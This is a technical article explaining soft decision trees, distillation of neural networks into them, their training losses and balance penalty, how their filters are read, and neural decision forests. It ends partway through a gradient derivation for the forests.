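# Soft decision trees and neural decision forests as stand-ins for neural networks

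## Decision trees, soft routing and distillation

A decision tree classifies an input through a chain of tests. Each test sits at a node, and its outcome decides which branch to follow, until the last branch ends in a leaf that holds the answer. In a soft decision tree, each node gives a probability for each branch, so every input reaches every leaf with some probability. Because these probabilities change smoothly, researchers can train the tree with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Some train a soft tree to copy an existing network, and others put soft trees on top of a network and train the two together. They do this because neural networks are accurate but hard to explain, whereas people can usually follow a decision tree. Researchers disagree about whether people can still follow a soft one.

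### Hard trees

In a hard decision tree, each input follows exactly one path from the root, the topmost node, to a leaf. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, illustrates this with a tree for credit applications at a simulated bank. The root tests whether the customer already has a loan, and if so, the tree rejects the application. Otherwise, the next node rejects customers with a balance below 10,354.5, and the last node approves only those older than 26.5. A clerk could explain any rejection in one sentence by citing the tests on the customer's path.

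All the tests in that tree are axis-aligned splits, which compare one input feature with a threshold. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of several or all features, such as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > t$. On a chart of two features, an axis-aligned split is a horizontal or vertical line, and an oblique split is a line at any angle. One slanted line can replace many horizontal and vertical ones, so oblique trees often need fewer nodes. However, each test is harder to interpret because the reader has to consider a list of weights instead of a single feature.

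Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, give the usual reason why trees are easy to explain. A classification depends on a fairly short sequence of decisions, and each decision is based directly on the input data. In a deep network, the effect of a hidden unit depends on what all the other units in its layer are doing, so studying the unit alone reveals little.

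Trees have weaknesses of their own. Standard algorithms such as CART build them greedily, choosing the split that best separates the classes at the root, fixing it, and moving down. Marton illustrates the problem with data on survival after a heart attack. CART splits first on a score for the motion of the heart wall because that is the best single split. It misses a much more accurate tree that uses different thresholds for that score depending on whether the patient has fluid around the heart. Searching all trees for the best one is impractical because their number grows exponentially with depth. And because each split divides the data, the lower nodes are fitted to very few examples and tend to overfit.

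Gradient descent could adjust all the splits together, but it cannot tune the thresholds of a hard tree. The method computes how the model's error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. If the bank's balance threshold moves from 10,354.5 to 10,354.6, every customer takes the same path as before unless someone's balance lies between the two figures. The error therefore stays the same, and its slope is zero. At the few points where a customer does switch sides, the error jumps and has no slope. A hard test is a step function, flat almost everywhere, and Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001) give this as the reason standard optimisation cannot tune it in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*. An axis-aligned tree must also choose a feature for each split, and no series of small steps leads from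 "balance" to "age". Oblique splits avoid that problem because their weights can vary continuously, which helps to explain why most soft trees use them.

### Replacing the step by a sigmoid

The remedy is to swap the step for a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. The usual choice is the sigmoid,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each inner node $i$ of a soft tree has a vector of weights $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$. For an input $x$ it computes the score $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ and turns it into a routing probability,

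$$p_i(x) = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

which is the share of the input that goes to the right child. The left child gets the rest, $1 - p_i(x)$. (Some papers swap left and right, and nothing depends on it.) A score of 0 gives an even split, a score of 2 gives 0.88 to the right, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The slope of the curve is $p_i(1-p_i)$. It peaks at 0.25 when the node is undecided, falls to about 0.10 at a score of 2, and never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent always has something to work with, if sometimes very little.

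To find how much of an input arrives at a leaf $\ell$, multiply the routing probabilities along the way. If $R_\ell$ is the set of nodes where the path to $\ell$ turns right and $L_\ell$ the set where it turns left, the path probability is

$$P^\ell(x) = \prod_{i \in R_\ell} p_i(x) \prod_{i \in L_\ell} \bigl(1 - p_i(x)\bigr).$$

In a tree with two levels of tests, a score of 2 at the root and 1 at its right child gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73 of turning right. The path that turns right at both has probability 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64. The path that turns right and then left has probability 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24, and the two leaves under the root's left child have a total probability of 0.12. The path probabilities of all the leaves always add up to 1.

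What waits at the leaf is a leaf distribution, a fixed set of class probabilities. For class $k$ it is

$$Q^\ell_k = \frac{e^{\phi^\ell_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{\phi^\ell_{k'}}},$$

where the $\phi$ are numbers that training adjusts. The input does not appear in this formula. It affects how much weight a leaf gets and has no effect on what the leaf contains, which is why Frosst and Hinton call each leaf a "bigot".

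As İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın (2012) point out in *Soft Decision Trees*, soft routing also lets every training example have some effect on every node, whereas a node in a hard tree learns only from the examples that reach it. This eases the shortage of data at deeper nodes. But an example's effect on a node is multiplied by all the routing probabilities on the path to that node, so the corrections shrink as the tree gets deeper. To deal with this, İrsoy and colleagues try several step sizes at each new split and keep the best.

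Multiplying every score by a constant $\beta$ before applying the sigmoid adjusts how soft the splits are. A large $\beta$ pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1; with $\beta = 5$, a score of 1 gives 0.993 instead of 0.73. Medina-Chico and colleagues describe the hard split as the limit of a soft one as this constant grows. Here, hardening means converting a trained soft tree into a hard one. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), on planning bridge maintenance, does this by using a very steep sigmoid and then "freezing" the tree into a hard oblique tree of the same depth. Some methods also reduce each oblique split to a single feature.

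### Three predictions from one tree

A hard tree gives one answer. A soft tree can give three, depending on how its user reads it.

The averaged prediction, $\sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\,Q^\ell$, weights each leaf's distribution $Q^\ell$ by its path probability $P^\ell(x)$ and sums the results. The most-probable-leaf method uses only the distribution of the leaf with the largest path probability. The greedy method starts at the root, takes the likelier branch at each node, and uses the distribution of the leaf it reaches. These methods can give different predictions. In a made-up tree for handwritten digits, the root sends an image right with probability 0.60 and left with probability 0.40. The right node then splits 0.55 to 0.45, and the left node splits 0.95 to 0.05. The greedy path goes right and ends at a leaf with path probability 0.33, but the most probable leaf is on the left, with path probability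 0.38.

| Leaf | Path probability | Probability of a 3 | Probability of a 5 | Probability of an 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, likelier branch) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B (right, other branch) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C (left, likelier branch) | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D (left, other branch) | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy path goes right and ends at leaf A, which predicts an 8. The most probable leaf is C, which predicts a 3. The averaged prediction gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.53, although 5 is not the top prediction of either leaf.

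Disagreement of this kind requires nodes that do not strongly favor one branch. A leaf with a path probability above one half, such as the 0.64 in the earlier example, is both the most probable leaf and the end of the greedy path. The average can still differ if that leaf's own distribution is close to a tie.

Papers differ in how they get a prediction from a soft tree. Frosst and Hinton report results for the most probable leaf. *Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) compares the average over leaves with the greedy path. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), which classifies birds and cars, treats the most probable leaf and the greedy path as two ways to turn its soft tree into a hard one at test time. The method of averaging also varies. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through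 Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) averages the raw scores at the leaves and then converts the result into probabilities.

Averaging over the leaves also takes more computation than following the greedy path. In a full tree of depth 8, the average involves all 255 inner nodes and 256 leaves, while the greedy path evaluates eight nodes. Finding the most probable leaf can take nearly as much work as averaging, since the best path may start with the less likely branch. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) describes a low-power chip for predicting low blood sugar that draws a branch at random at each node, according to the routing probabilities, so that repeated draws approximate the average.

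### Distillation

A soft tree can learn from labelled data like any other classifier, or it can learn by distillation. In distillation, a large trained model, the teacher, labels the examples, and a smaller or simpler model, the student, learns to reproduce those outputs. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles into small, fast models this way, usually with little loss in performance. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation and gave it its present form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

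An ordinary label gives only an image's class, such as 2. A teacher network outputs a probability for every class, and these probabilities are called soft targets when they are used as training labels for a student. Hinton and colleagues argue that much of the information is in the probabilities of the wrong classes. Given an image of a BMW, a good network assigns "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still a far higher one than "carrot". For one handwritten 2, a teacher may assign $10^{-6}$ to "3" and $10^{-9}$ to "7", while for another 2 the order may be reversed. The student therefore learns which 2s resemble 3s and which resemble 7s. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) similarly argues that images with high probabilities for several classes probably lie close to the boundary between those classes, which a plain label doesn't show.

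Numbers as small as $10^{-9}$ have almost no influence on training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for class $i$, the softened probability is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

with a temperature $T$ that is normally 1. At $T = 5$ the first 2 in the example has a 3 at about 6% of the probability of a 2, and a 7 at about 1.6%. The order is unchanged, but the differences are now large enough to learn from. The student trains at the same temperature and returns to $T = 1$ for use. When true labels are available, a second term in the training objective, with a lower weight, rewards the student for getting them right.

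The 2015 experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, show how much distillation can transfer. The teacher, a large network, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller student network made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft targets. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had no protection against overfitting. More surprisingly, a student trained with soft targets but without any images of 3s misread only 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test set. A single correction to its overall tendency to answer "3" reduced that to 14, although the correction was chosen using the test set. The student had learned to recognize 3s from the soft targets on other digits.

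Those students were neural networks. However, Hinton and colleagues define a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of its parameters, and under that definition the student can be a different kind of model. It needs to output class probabilities and be trainable by gradient descent, and a soft tree meets both requirements. Newer variants of distillation also align the student's hidden layers with the teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) mentions these variants but matches only outputs. Matching outputs is also the natural choice for a tree that tests the raw input, because it has no hidden layers to align.

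A student tree can be judged by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct answer, or by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the teacher network, right or wrong. Suppose teacher and student are each 80% accurate. If they make identical mistakes, fidelity is 100%; if their mistakes never overlap, it is 60%. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a tree reproduces what the network does. Copying the teacher's errors raises a student's fidelity but lowers its accuracy. Attempts to explain networks with trees predate both distillation and deep learning. In a survey of models that combine trees and networks, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) describe fidelity as the criterion of TREPAN, a 1990s algorithm that built hard trees by querying a trained network.

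### Where soft trees came from

The soft tree has more than one precursor. Jordan and Jacobs (1991), in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, described a system of networks that compete to divide the input space into nested regions, with a separate mapping for each region. Jordan and Jacobs (1994), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, turned this into a tree of probabilistic gates with simple linear models, called "experts", at the leaves. The soft decision tree defined above is the special case in which each expert's output does not depend on the input.

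Another line of work started from ordinary decision trees. In *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, Suárez and Lutsko (1999) took a finished CART tree, let each example belong partly to several nodes, and tuned all the splits together with a rule similar to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks. Tanno and colleagues call this the first soft decision tree. The 1999 abstract describes the model as remaining "easily interpretable". Two years later, writing with Medina-Chico, the same two researchers conceded that some interpretability is lost because no single leaf is solely responsible for a prediction, a point that anticipates much of the later argument.

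In 2012, İrsoy and colleagues grew soft trees node by node and compared them with hard trees on twenty data sets. On the ten regression sets, the soft trees had significantly lower error on six and tied on the other four. On the ten classification sets, they won on three, lost on two and tied on five, which does not support the abstract's claim of significantly higher accuracy in general. On a spam email data set, the soft tree reached 78% accuracy and the hard tree 90%. The soft trees were nearly always much smaller, in one case with 17 nodes against 1,072, but the node counts exaggerate how much simpler they are because each soft node weighs every feature while each hard node tests only one.

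Later work takes three views of soft trees. Frosst and Hinton see the soft tree as a readable replacement for a neural network, and use distillation to recover some of the lost accuracy. Neural decision forests are ensembles of soft trees whose routing probabilities are outputs of a neural network. They are designed mainly to classify accurately using features the network has learned, rather than to be readable. Critics such as Marton argue that soft trees lose the readability of hard trees because they average over many paths and test many features at once, and that anyone who wants a tree for its explanations should train a hard tree instead.

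## The soft tree as a readable replacement for a network

*Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (2026) credits the soft tree to İrsoy and colleagues and describes Frosst and Hinton as returning to it for a new purpose, to turn a neural network into a model whose decisions people can read. Frosst and Hinton presented that idea at a 2017 workshop on comprehensibility and explanation in AI. In their paper, they argue for giving up on explaining networks from the inside, describe how to train a tree to replace the network, and give a few examples of what they learned by examining the finished trees.

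### Decisions in place of features

The case for replacing a network with a soft tree starts from the difficulty of interpreting hidden units. Researchers can tell what activates a unit in the first hidden layer, because its inputs are raw data such as pixels, and what a unit in the last one does, because its output feeds straight into the class scores. Neither explanation works for units in the layers between, and the effect of each depends on the activity of its neighbours. Frosst and Hinton add that a network can reach reliable answers by combining a very large number of weak statistical regularities. Some of these are true of the data in general and others are accidents of the particular training set, but nothing in the network shows which are which. They conclude that "it seems wise to abandon the idea" of explaining a classification through the individual hidden units.

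A trained network assigns an output to every input, and a soft tree can learn to assign similar outputs by different means. The network builds features out of other features, so a unit in the sixth layer responds to combinations of combinations of pixels. A tree of the kind Frosst and Hinton use makes a series of decisions, each based directly on the pixels, so the eighth decision on a path is no more abstract than the first. Frosst and Hinton call this relying on hierarchical decisions instead of hierarchical features, and it is central to their argument.

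After training, the user discards the network and takes predictions from the tree, which Frosst and Hinton expect to be slightly less accurate but often much faster. Two other approaches to explanation that they discuss keep the network. One searches for an input that strongly excites a chosen neuron, but many other inputs would excite it equally, so the result gives a poor idea of everything the neuron responds to. The other, by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input, and the user needs a new model for each neighbourhood. A soft tree is a single model for all inputs. Because the tree itself makes the prediction, the tests on the path to a leaf are the steps that led to that leaf's answer, not a guess at how another model reached it. The case for using the tree does not depend on whether it also explains the network it copied.

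Training a network first, even though the tree will replace it, helps make up for the shortage of data in the lower parts of the tree. This shortage makes trees overfit with fewer parameters than networks do. If there are plenty of unlabelled examples, or a generative model that can produce realistic ones, the network can label them to provide more training data for the lower nodes. Otherwise, its soft targets still carry more information per example than plain labels. The reported experiments rely on soft targets.

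### Building and training the tree

In Frosst and Hinton's procedure, the designer picks a depth, every branch runs to that depth, and each extra level doubles the number of leaves. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) instead grows its trees, which model doctors' decisions. It begins with one inner node and two leaves, splits a leaf, and keeps the split only if predictions on held-out data improve. At the end it prunes branches that almost no patient reaches. The size of the tree adapts to the problem, but training involves many rounds of local adjustment, while Frosst and Hinton's procedure has a single round of training.

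Frosst and Hinton call a node's weight vector its filter. For the MNIST digits, each filter has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, so the 255 filters of a depth-8 tree have about 200,000 weights in all. Every node takes the same image as input and passes down only the probability of the image going to each child.

To avoid very soft decisions, they multiply each node's score by a sharpening constant $\beta$, which they call the inverse temperature. The tree could produce the same routing probabilities without $\beta$ if all its weights and constants were $\beta$ times larger, but $\beta$ changes how the tree trains. When $\beta$ is large, small random starting weights produce sharper decisions. With plain gradient descent, the product $\beta w_i$ also moves $\beta^2$ times as far at each step as it would without $\beta$, because one factor of $\beta$ comes from the gradient and another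 from multiplying $w_i$ by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is too high, the sigmoid is so close to a step function that gradient descent runs into numerical trouble, as *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* points out. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) describes $\beta$ as either a constant that the designer sets or another parameter to learn.

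The model's nickname, the hierarchical mixture of bigots, refers to the "bigots" at its leaves and plays on Jordan and Jacobs's hierarchical mixture of experts. Each bigot gives the same output for every input, which makes the tree easier to read. If the leaves contained models of their own, a reader who had followed the path to a leaf would still have to work out what the leaf did with the input.

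Training adjusts all the filters, constants and leaf distributions together in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. Unlike in CART, the root's test can still change late in training in response to changes at the leaves.

The targets combine the true labels with the teacher's predictions, in proportions the paper doesn't give. As an invented example, suppose the two are mixed equally, and for an image of a 3 the teacher predicts probabilities of 0.8 for "3" and 0.2 for "8". The target would then be 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "8". Other researchers have trained the same kind of tree with less information. Dahlin and colleagues copy a network that learned a control task by trial and error. They pair each situation with the action the network chose, but leave out how strongly it favoured that action. Pace and colleagues have no teacher network, only records of what doctors did.

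### Scoring each leaf or scoring the average

Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the tree is on an example. For an input $x$ with target distribution $T$, Frosst and Hinton print

$$L(x) = -\log\Bigl(\sum_{\ell} P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k\Bigr).$$

This cannot be what they computed. Each $Q^\ell_k$ is a probability, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and so is the whole sum inside the brackets. The outer logarithm exists only for positive numbers. The sentence that introduces the formula describes something simpler, the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by the leaf's path probability. Cross-entropy measures how badly one distribution fits another. When the target puts all its weight on the right class, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the leaf gives to that class. Written out, the sentence gives

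$$L_{\text{leaf}}(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k ,$$

which may be called the leaf-by-leaf loss. Pace and colleagues use this form.

Dahlin and colleagues repair the formula differently. They keep the outer logarithm and move the minus sign inside it, which gives $\log L_{\text{leaf}}$. This has the same minimum for a single example, but it changes how much each example counts over a whole training set. The slope of $\log L$ is the slope of $L$ divided by $L$, so the slope is ten times as large as it would be without the logarithm for an example with a loss of 0.1, and half as large for one with a loss of 2. Training therefore favours examples that the tree already handles well. (If a program averages the loss over a batch before taking the logarithm, the division affects only the size of the step.) The version without the outer logarithm fits Frosst and Hinton's description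 better.

An obvious alternative is to average the leaves first and score the result:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(x) = -\sum_k T_k \log \sum_{\ell} P^\ell(x)\, Q^\ell_k .$$

If an image reaches two leaves with path probability 0.5 each, and one leaf gives the right class probability 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1, the leaf-by-leaf loss is the average of $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$ and $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$, which is 1.20. The averaged prediction gives the right class probability 0.5, so its loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. The leaf-by-leaf loss is never smaller than the loss of the averaged prediction, because $-\log$ is convex, so a probability below the average raises the loss more than one equally far above it lowers the loss. The two losses are equal only if all the leaves that the image reaches agree on the probability of each class that has nonzero probability in the target.

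The leaf-by-leaf loss is the average loss from drawing one leaf at random, according to the path probabilities, and using that leaf alone. It suits Frosst and Hinton's method, which predicts from the single most probable leaf, because it trains each leaf to give the whole answer. In the example, the leaf-by-leaf loss gives an upward correction of 0.45 to the bad leaf's score for the right class and 0.05 to the good leaf's, while the averaged loss gives each 0.09. The averaged loss penalizes a bad leaf fairly little as long as a good one compensates for it, but a reader who looks only at the bad leaf would get the wrong answer.

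The difference is clearer with soft targets. Suppose the teacher assigns an image equal probabilities of being a 3 or an 8, and the image reaches two leaves with equal probability. One leaf gives 0.99 to "3" and 0.01 to "8", and the other does the reverse. Their average matches the teacher exactly, so the averaged loss is 0.69, the lowest possible for this target. The leaf-by-leaf loss is 2.31. It would fall to 0.69 if the image went to a leaf that gave 0.5 to each digit. Training leaf by leaf therefore favors representing the teacher's uncertainty inside a leaf, where a reader can see it, while training on the average also lets the tree represent it by splitting the image between two confident leaves.

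Hinton had faced a similar choice a quarter of a century before. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), which he co-wrote, considered a system in which a gating network shares out inputs among several expert networks. If the error compares the target with a blend of the experts' outputs, each expert has to cancel the error the others leave, and the system tends to use many experts for each input. The system tends to devote a single expert to each input if the error instead compares each expert with the target separately, weighted by its share. In his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton describes this as a choice between encouraging cooperation and encouraging specialisation. The leaf-by-leaf loss compares each leaf with the target separately, as the second error does with experts.

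Training on the averaged prediction doesn't necessarily produce leaves that are accurate only in combination. The error that caused so much cooperation in the 1991 paper was the squared distance between the target and the blended output. $L_{\text{avg}}$ corresponds instead to that paper's other loss, the negative log probability of the target under a mixture of the experts, which Jacobs and colleagues used in their experiments because it performed better. When each expert's error is weighted only by its share, the expert that fits an example best can be the slowest to adapt to it early in training. The mixture loss corrects this by giving more weight to experts that do better than the rest. Jacobs and Jordan (1990), in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, report that with the mixture loss, too, one expert typically learns each training pattern. Either loss can therefore lead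 to specialised leaves, but the leaf-by-leaf loss also penalises every leaf that receives part of an input and predicts its target badly, regardless of what the other leaves predict.

The gap between the two losses also closes as the splits sharpen. If almost all of an image's probability goes to one leaf, both losses reduce to the loss at that leaf. *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees* (2017) shows that, with very steep splits, minimising the averaged loss amounts to minimising how mixed the classes are in the leaves, with each leaf weighted by the number of examples it holds. Older greedy algorithms use much the same criterion, called information gain, to choose one split at a time, and the averaged loss extends it to the whole tree at once.

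Not every later tree follows Frosst and Hinton in this. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* trains its tree on the same blend of leaf scores that the tree uses to predict, so its loss also matches how the tree is used. A mismatch would likely cause problems, because training a tree on the blend does not directly make each leaf accurate when read on its own.

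### Keeping both branches in use

Frosst and Hinton found that their trees tended to get stuck in training, with some nodes sending almost everything to one side. The slope of the loss shows how that happens. For one input, let $C_R$ be the average cost of the leaves below the node's right child, weighted by how the input would spread among them, and let $C_L$ be the same for the left. Then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{leaf}}}{\partial w_i} = P^i(x)\;\beta\, p_i(x)\bigl(1-p_i(x)\bigr)\,(C_R - C_L)\; x ,$$

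where $P^i(x)$ is the path probability of the node. If the right side is cheaper, training raises the probability of going right. The size of the correction depends on how much of the input arrives at the node, how undecided the node is, and how much the two sides differ.

Suppose a node drifts until it sends 99% of every input right. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ falls to about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a node that splits inputs evenly, so the filter barely changes. The left subtree receives only 1% of each input, and corrections to its leaves shrink in proportion. It therefore keeps predicting poorly, $C_L$ stays high, and the small remaining gradient pushes the node further right, leaving half of the tree below it almost unused.

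A sharp decision on a single input is no problem; that is what $\beta$ is there to encourage. The trouble comes when a node makes the same decision for all inputs. The remedy therefore works on the average. For each node, Frosst and Hinton compute the mean routing probability over the training examples, weighted by how much of each example arrives:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_x P^i(x)\, p_i(x)}{\sum_x P^i(x)} .$$

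If a node receives 0.8 of one image and sends it right with probability 0.9, and receives 0.1 of another and sends it right with probability 0.2, then $\alpha_i = (0.72 + 0.02)/0.9 = 0.82$. The penalty is the cross-entropy between an even split and the actual one, summed over the inner nodes and multiplied by a strength $\lambda$ that the designer sets:

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \bigl[\,0.5\log\alpha_i + 0.5\log(1-\alpha_i)\,\bigr].$$

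The penalty is smallest at an even split and grows without limit as a node becomes one-sided. Its gradient also doesn't vanish where the sigmoid is flat. If a node treats all inputs alike, so that $p_i = \alpha_i$ for each, the slope of the penalty with respect to the sigmoid's input is $\lambda(\alpha_i - 0.5)$, because the steepness of the logarithm near zero exactly cancels the flatness of the sigmoid. The table shows the values before multiplying by $\lambda$.

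| Average share going right | Penalty | Slope of the sigmoid | Pull back towards an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

At 0.99 the ordinary loss has almost no grip on the node, and the penalty pulls harder than at 0.9.

An even average doesn't guarantee a useful test. A node that sends half of every image each way has $\alpha_i = 0.5$, and so does a node that sends all the 3s left and all the 8s right, if there are equally many. The penalty is the same for both, so the loss has to favour the second. The penalty also doesn't help when a node's two sides give identical answers, since $C_R - C_L$ is then zero and the loss provides no signal. This happens mainly in trees that grow during training, when a leaf splits into two copies of itself. *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* describes it as a worse dead end than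 the similar one that occurs when a network grows by duplicating a neuron. Pace and colleagues add random noise to the new leaves so that they differ from the start.

Frosst and Hinton raise a good objection to their own penalty on uneven splits. Near the root, a good tree plausibly uses both sides about equally, since ten digits can divide into two groups of five. But a node near the bottom may receive only two kinds of input in unequal numbers. If 90% of its inputs are 3s and 10% are 8s, the correct split is 90 to 10, yet the penalty is 1.20 for that split and only 0.69 for a useless even one. Pushing such a node towards balance could make the tree less accurate.

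The penalty weakens with depth, in proportion to $2^{-d}$. With the root at depth 0, the penalty has one sixteenth of its full strength at depth 4 and 1/128 at the lowest inner nodes of a depth-8 tree, where the extra penalty for the correct 90–10 split falls from 0.51 to 0.004. Since the number of nodes doubles at each level while the strength halves, the penalty's total strength is the same at every level.

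It is also hard to estimate $\alpha_i$ at deep nodes. In a batch of 128 images, a node at depth 7 receives the equivalent of one image on average, so its $\alpha_i$ for that batch is mostly noise. Frosst and Hinton replace it with a running average over past batches that gives older batches progressively less weight, and they lengthen the averaging window exponentially with depth. If the window doubles at each level, as the data halve, all the averages rest on about the same amount of data. The averages lag somewhat behind the current tree because they include routing probabilities from earlier versions of it.

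Frosst and Hinton write that the penalty increased accuracy and that the decay and the running averages together made it "much better", but they give no figures for a tree without them. Pace and colleagues include the penalty with its decay. They found that it did not significantly affect training, but kept it because of Frosst and Hinton's favourable report in 2017. The two findings are compatible because Pace and colleagues grow small trees and reject any split that fails to improve predictions, which would already remove many nodes that send everything one way, whereas a full-depth tree trained all at once has no such check.

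### Reading the trees

A filter on an image has one weight per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image in which each pixel's brightness shows its weight. Ink where the weights are positive raises the probability that the digit takes the right branch, and ink where they are negative lowers it. Frosst and Hinton draw an MNIST tree of depth 4 this way, with 15 filters at the inner nodes, 16 class distributions at the leaves, and the digits that are still likely on each branch.

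The main example is the rightmost node of the bottom row. Only 3 and 8 remain likely there, and the filter responds to two areas where ink would join the ends of a 3 and turn it into an 8. A person telling the two digits apart might well look in the same places. But this interpretation depends on knowing which digits reach the node. At the root, the same filter would also respond to a 0 or a 6, which can have ink in those areas too, so nobody would describe it as a test for 8s.

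To explain a single classification, the user lists the filters on the path to the chosen leaf and which way the image went at each. In the pictured tree, that means four filters and four directions. Averaging over all the leaves would involve every filter in the tree, so Frosst and Hinton prefer to predict from one leaf, even though averaging is marginally more accurate. Their best result on the digits, 96.76% accuracy against the network's 99.21%, comes from a tree of depth 8, which has 255 filters in total and eight steps in each explanation. The paper doesn't picture this larger tree, so its evidence of readability comes from a smaller one.

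The other example is Connect4, a game in which two players drop pieces into an upright grid and try to get four in a row. Each board position in the data set is labelled with the final result, a win for either player or a tie. Frosst and Hinton conclude from the filter at the root that there are two types of game, one with pieces on the edges of the board and one with pieces in the centre. They suggest that the two types develop so differently that it helped to separate them at the first split.

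The digit example describes what a node does, and a reader can check that description against the picture. The Connect4 example also makes a claim about the game, and the filter supports only part of that claim. It shows that the root separates edge positions from central ones. This could be because the two kinds of game unfold differently, but the balance penalty acts at full strength on the root and favours any test that divides the positions evenly. One tree is also weak evidence about the game, since Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) found in *CDT* that soft trees trained to imitate the same controller can differ markedly from run to run. A fair test would be to train several trees on the same positions and check whether they all begin by separating edge from centre.

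Both examples use data with a spatial layout, which Frosst and Hinton say they concentrated on for visualization. They also trained a tree on the Letter data set, which describes capital letters by simple numerical attributes, but they report only its accuracy and don't interpret its filters. Weights for unrelated attributes don't form a recognizable image. For such data, Shamir's (2025) recent implementation of Frosst and Hinton's model, described in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, prints only the features with the largest weights at each node. A tree for heart-failure patients shows a few clinical measurements at each node, along with the branch probabilities and leaf scores. This is much easier to read than the full filter, but the omitted weights still affect each patient's path through the tree.

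## The soft forest as a classifier on learned features

Frosst and Hinton's tree works on raw pixels and replaces a whole network. Two years earlier, *Deep Neural Decision Forests* (Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues, 2015) replaced only the last layer of an image-recognition network with a forest of soft trees, and trained the forest and the rest of the network together. That layer is normally a softmax layer, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features below it and converts the scores into probabilities.

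Here the trees learn from the true labels rather than from a teacher, and the network beneath them stays in use because it supplies the features they test. Kontschieder and colleagues wanted better accuracy and do not present the trees as an explanation. They started from a weakness of random forests, which are large collections of hard trees that vote on each answer. Random forests were among the best classifiers for hand-designed features, but they could not improve those features, because their greedy training, unlike the training of soft trees, produces no gradient to pass down to a network.

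### From network outputs to routing probabilities

Each split node $i$ uses one output of the network's last layer, $f_i(x)$, as its score, and a sigmoid turns it into the routing probability $p_i(x) = \sigma(f_i(x))$. Path probabilities, leaf distributions and each tree's averaged prediction then work as in any soft tree, and the forest averages the predictions of its trees. If the network has no hidden layers, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the result is an ordinary forest of soft oblique trees. With a deep network, each node tests a feature that many layers compute from the pixels.

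The loss is the averaged loss $L_{\text{avg}}$ from the previous section. For a single tree and an image with the label $y$, it is

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid x) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\, Q^\ell_y .$$

Each leaf adds one term to the sum. Dividing that term by the total gives the leaf's share of the credit for the right answer,

$$A_\ell = \frac{P^\ell(x)\,Q^\ell_y}{P(y \mid x)} ,$$

and the credit $A_i$ of an inner node is the sum of the shares of all the leaves below it. If $A_R$ is the credit of the node's right child, the slope of the loss with respect to the node's score is

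$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = A_i\, p_i(x) - A_R .$$

The slope is zero when the right side's share of the node's credit equals the probability of going right. Suppose a tree's single node sends an image of a 3 right with probability 0.6. The right leaf gives "3" a probability of 0.9 and the left leaf gives it 0.2. The averaged prediction for "3" is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, and the right leaf's share of the credit is 0.54/0.62 = 0.87. The slope is 0.6 − 0.87 = −0.27, so gradient descent raises the score and sends more of the image right.

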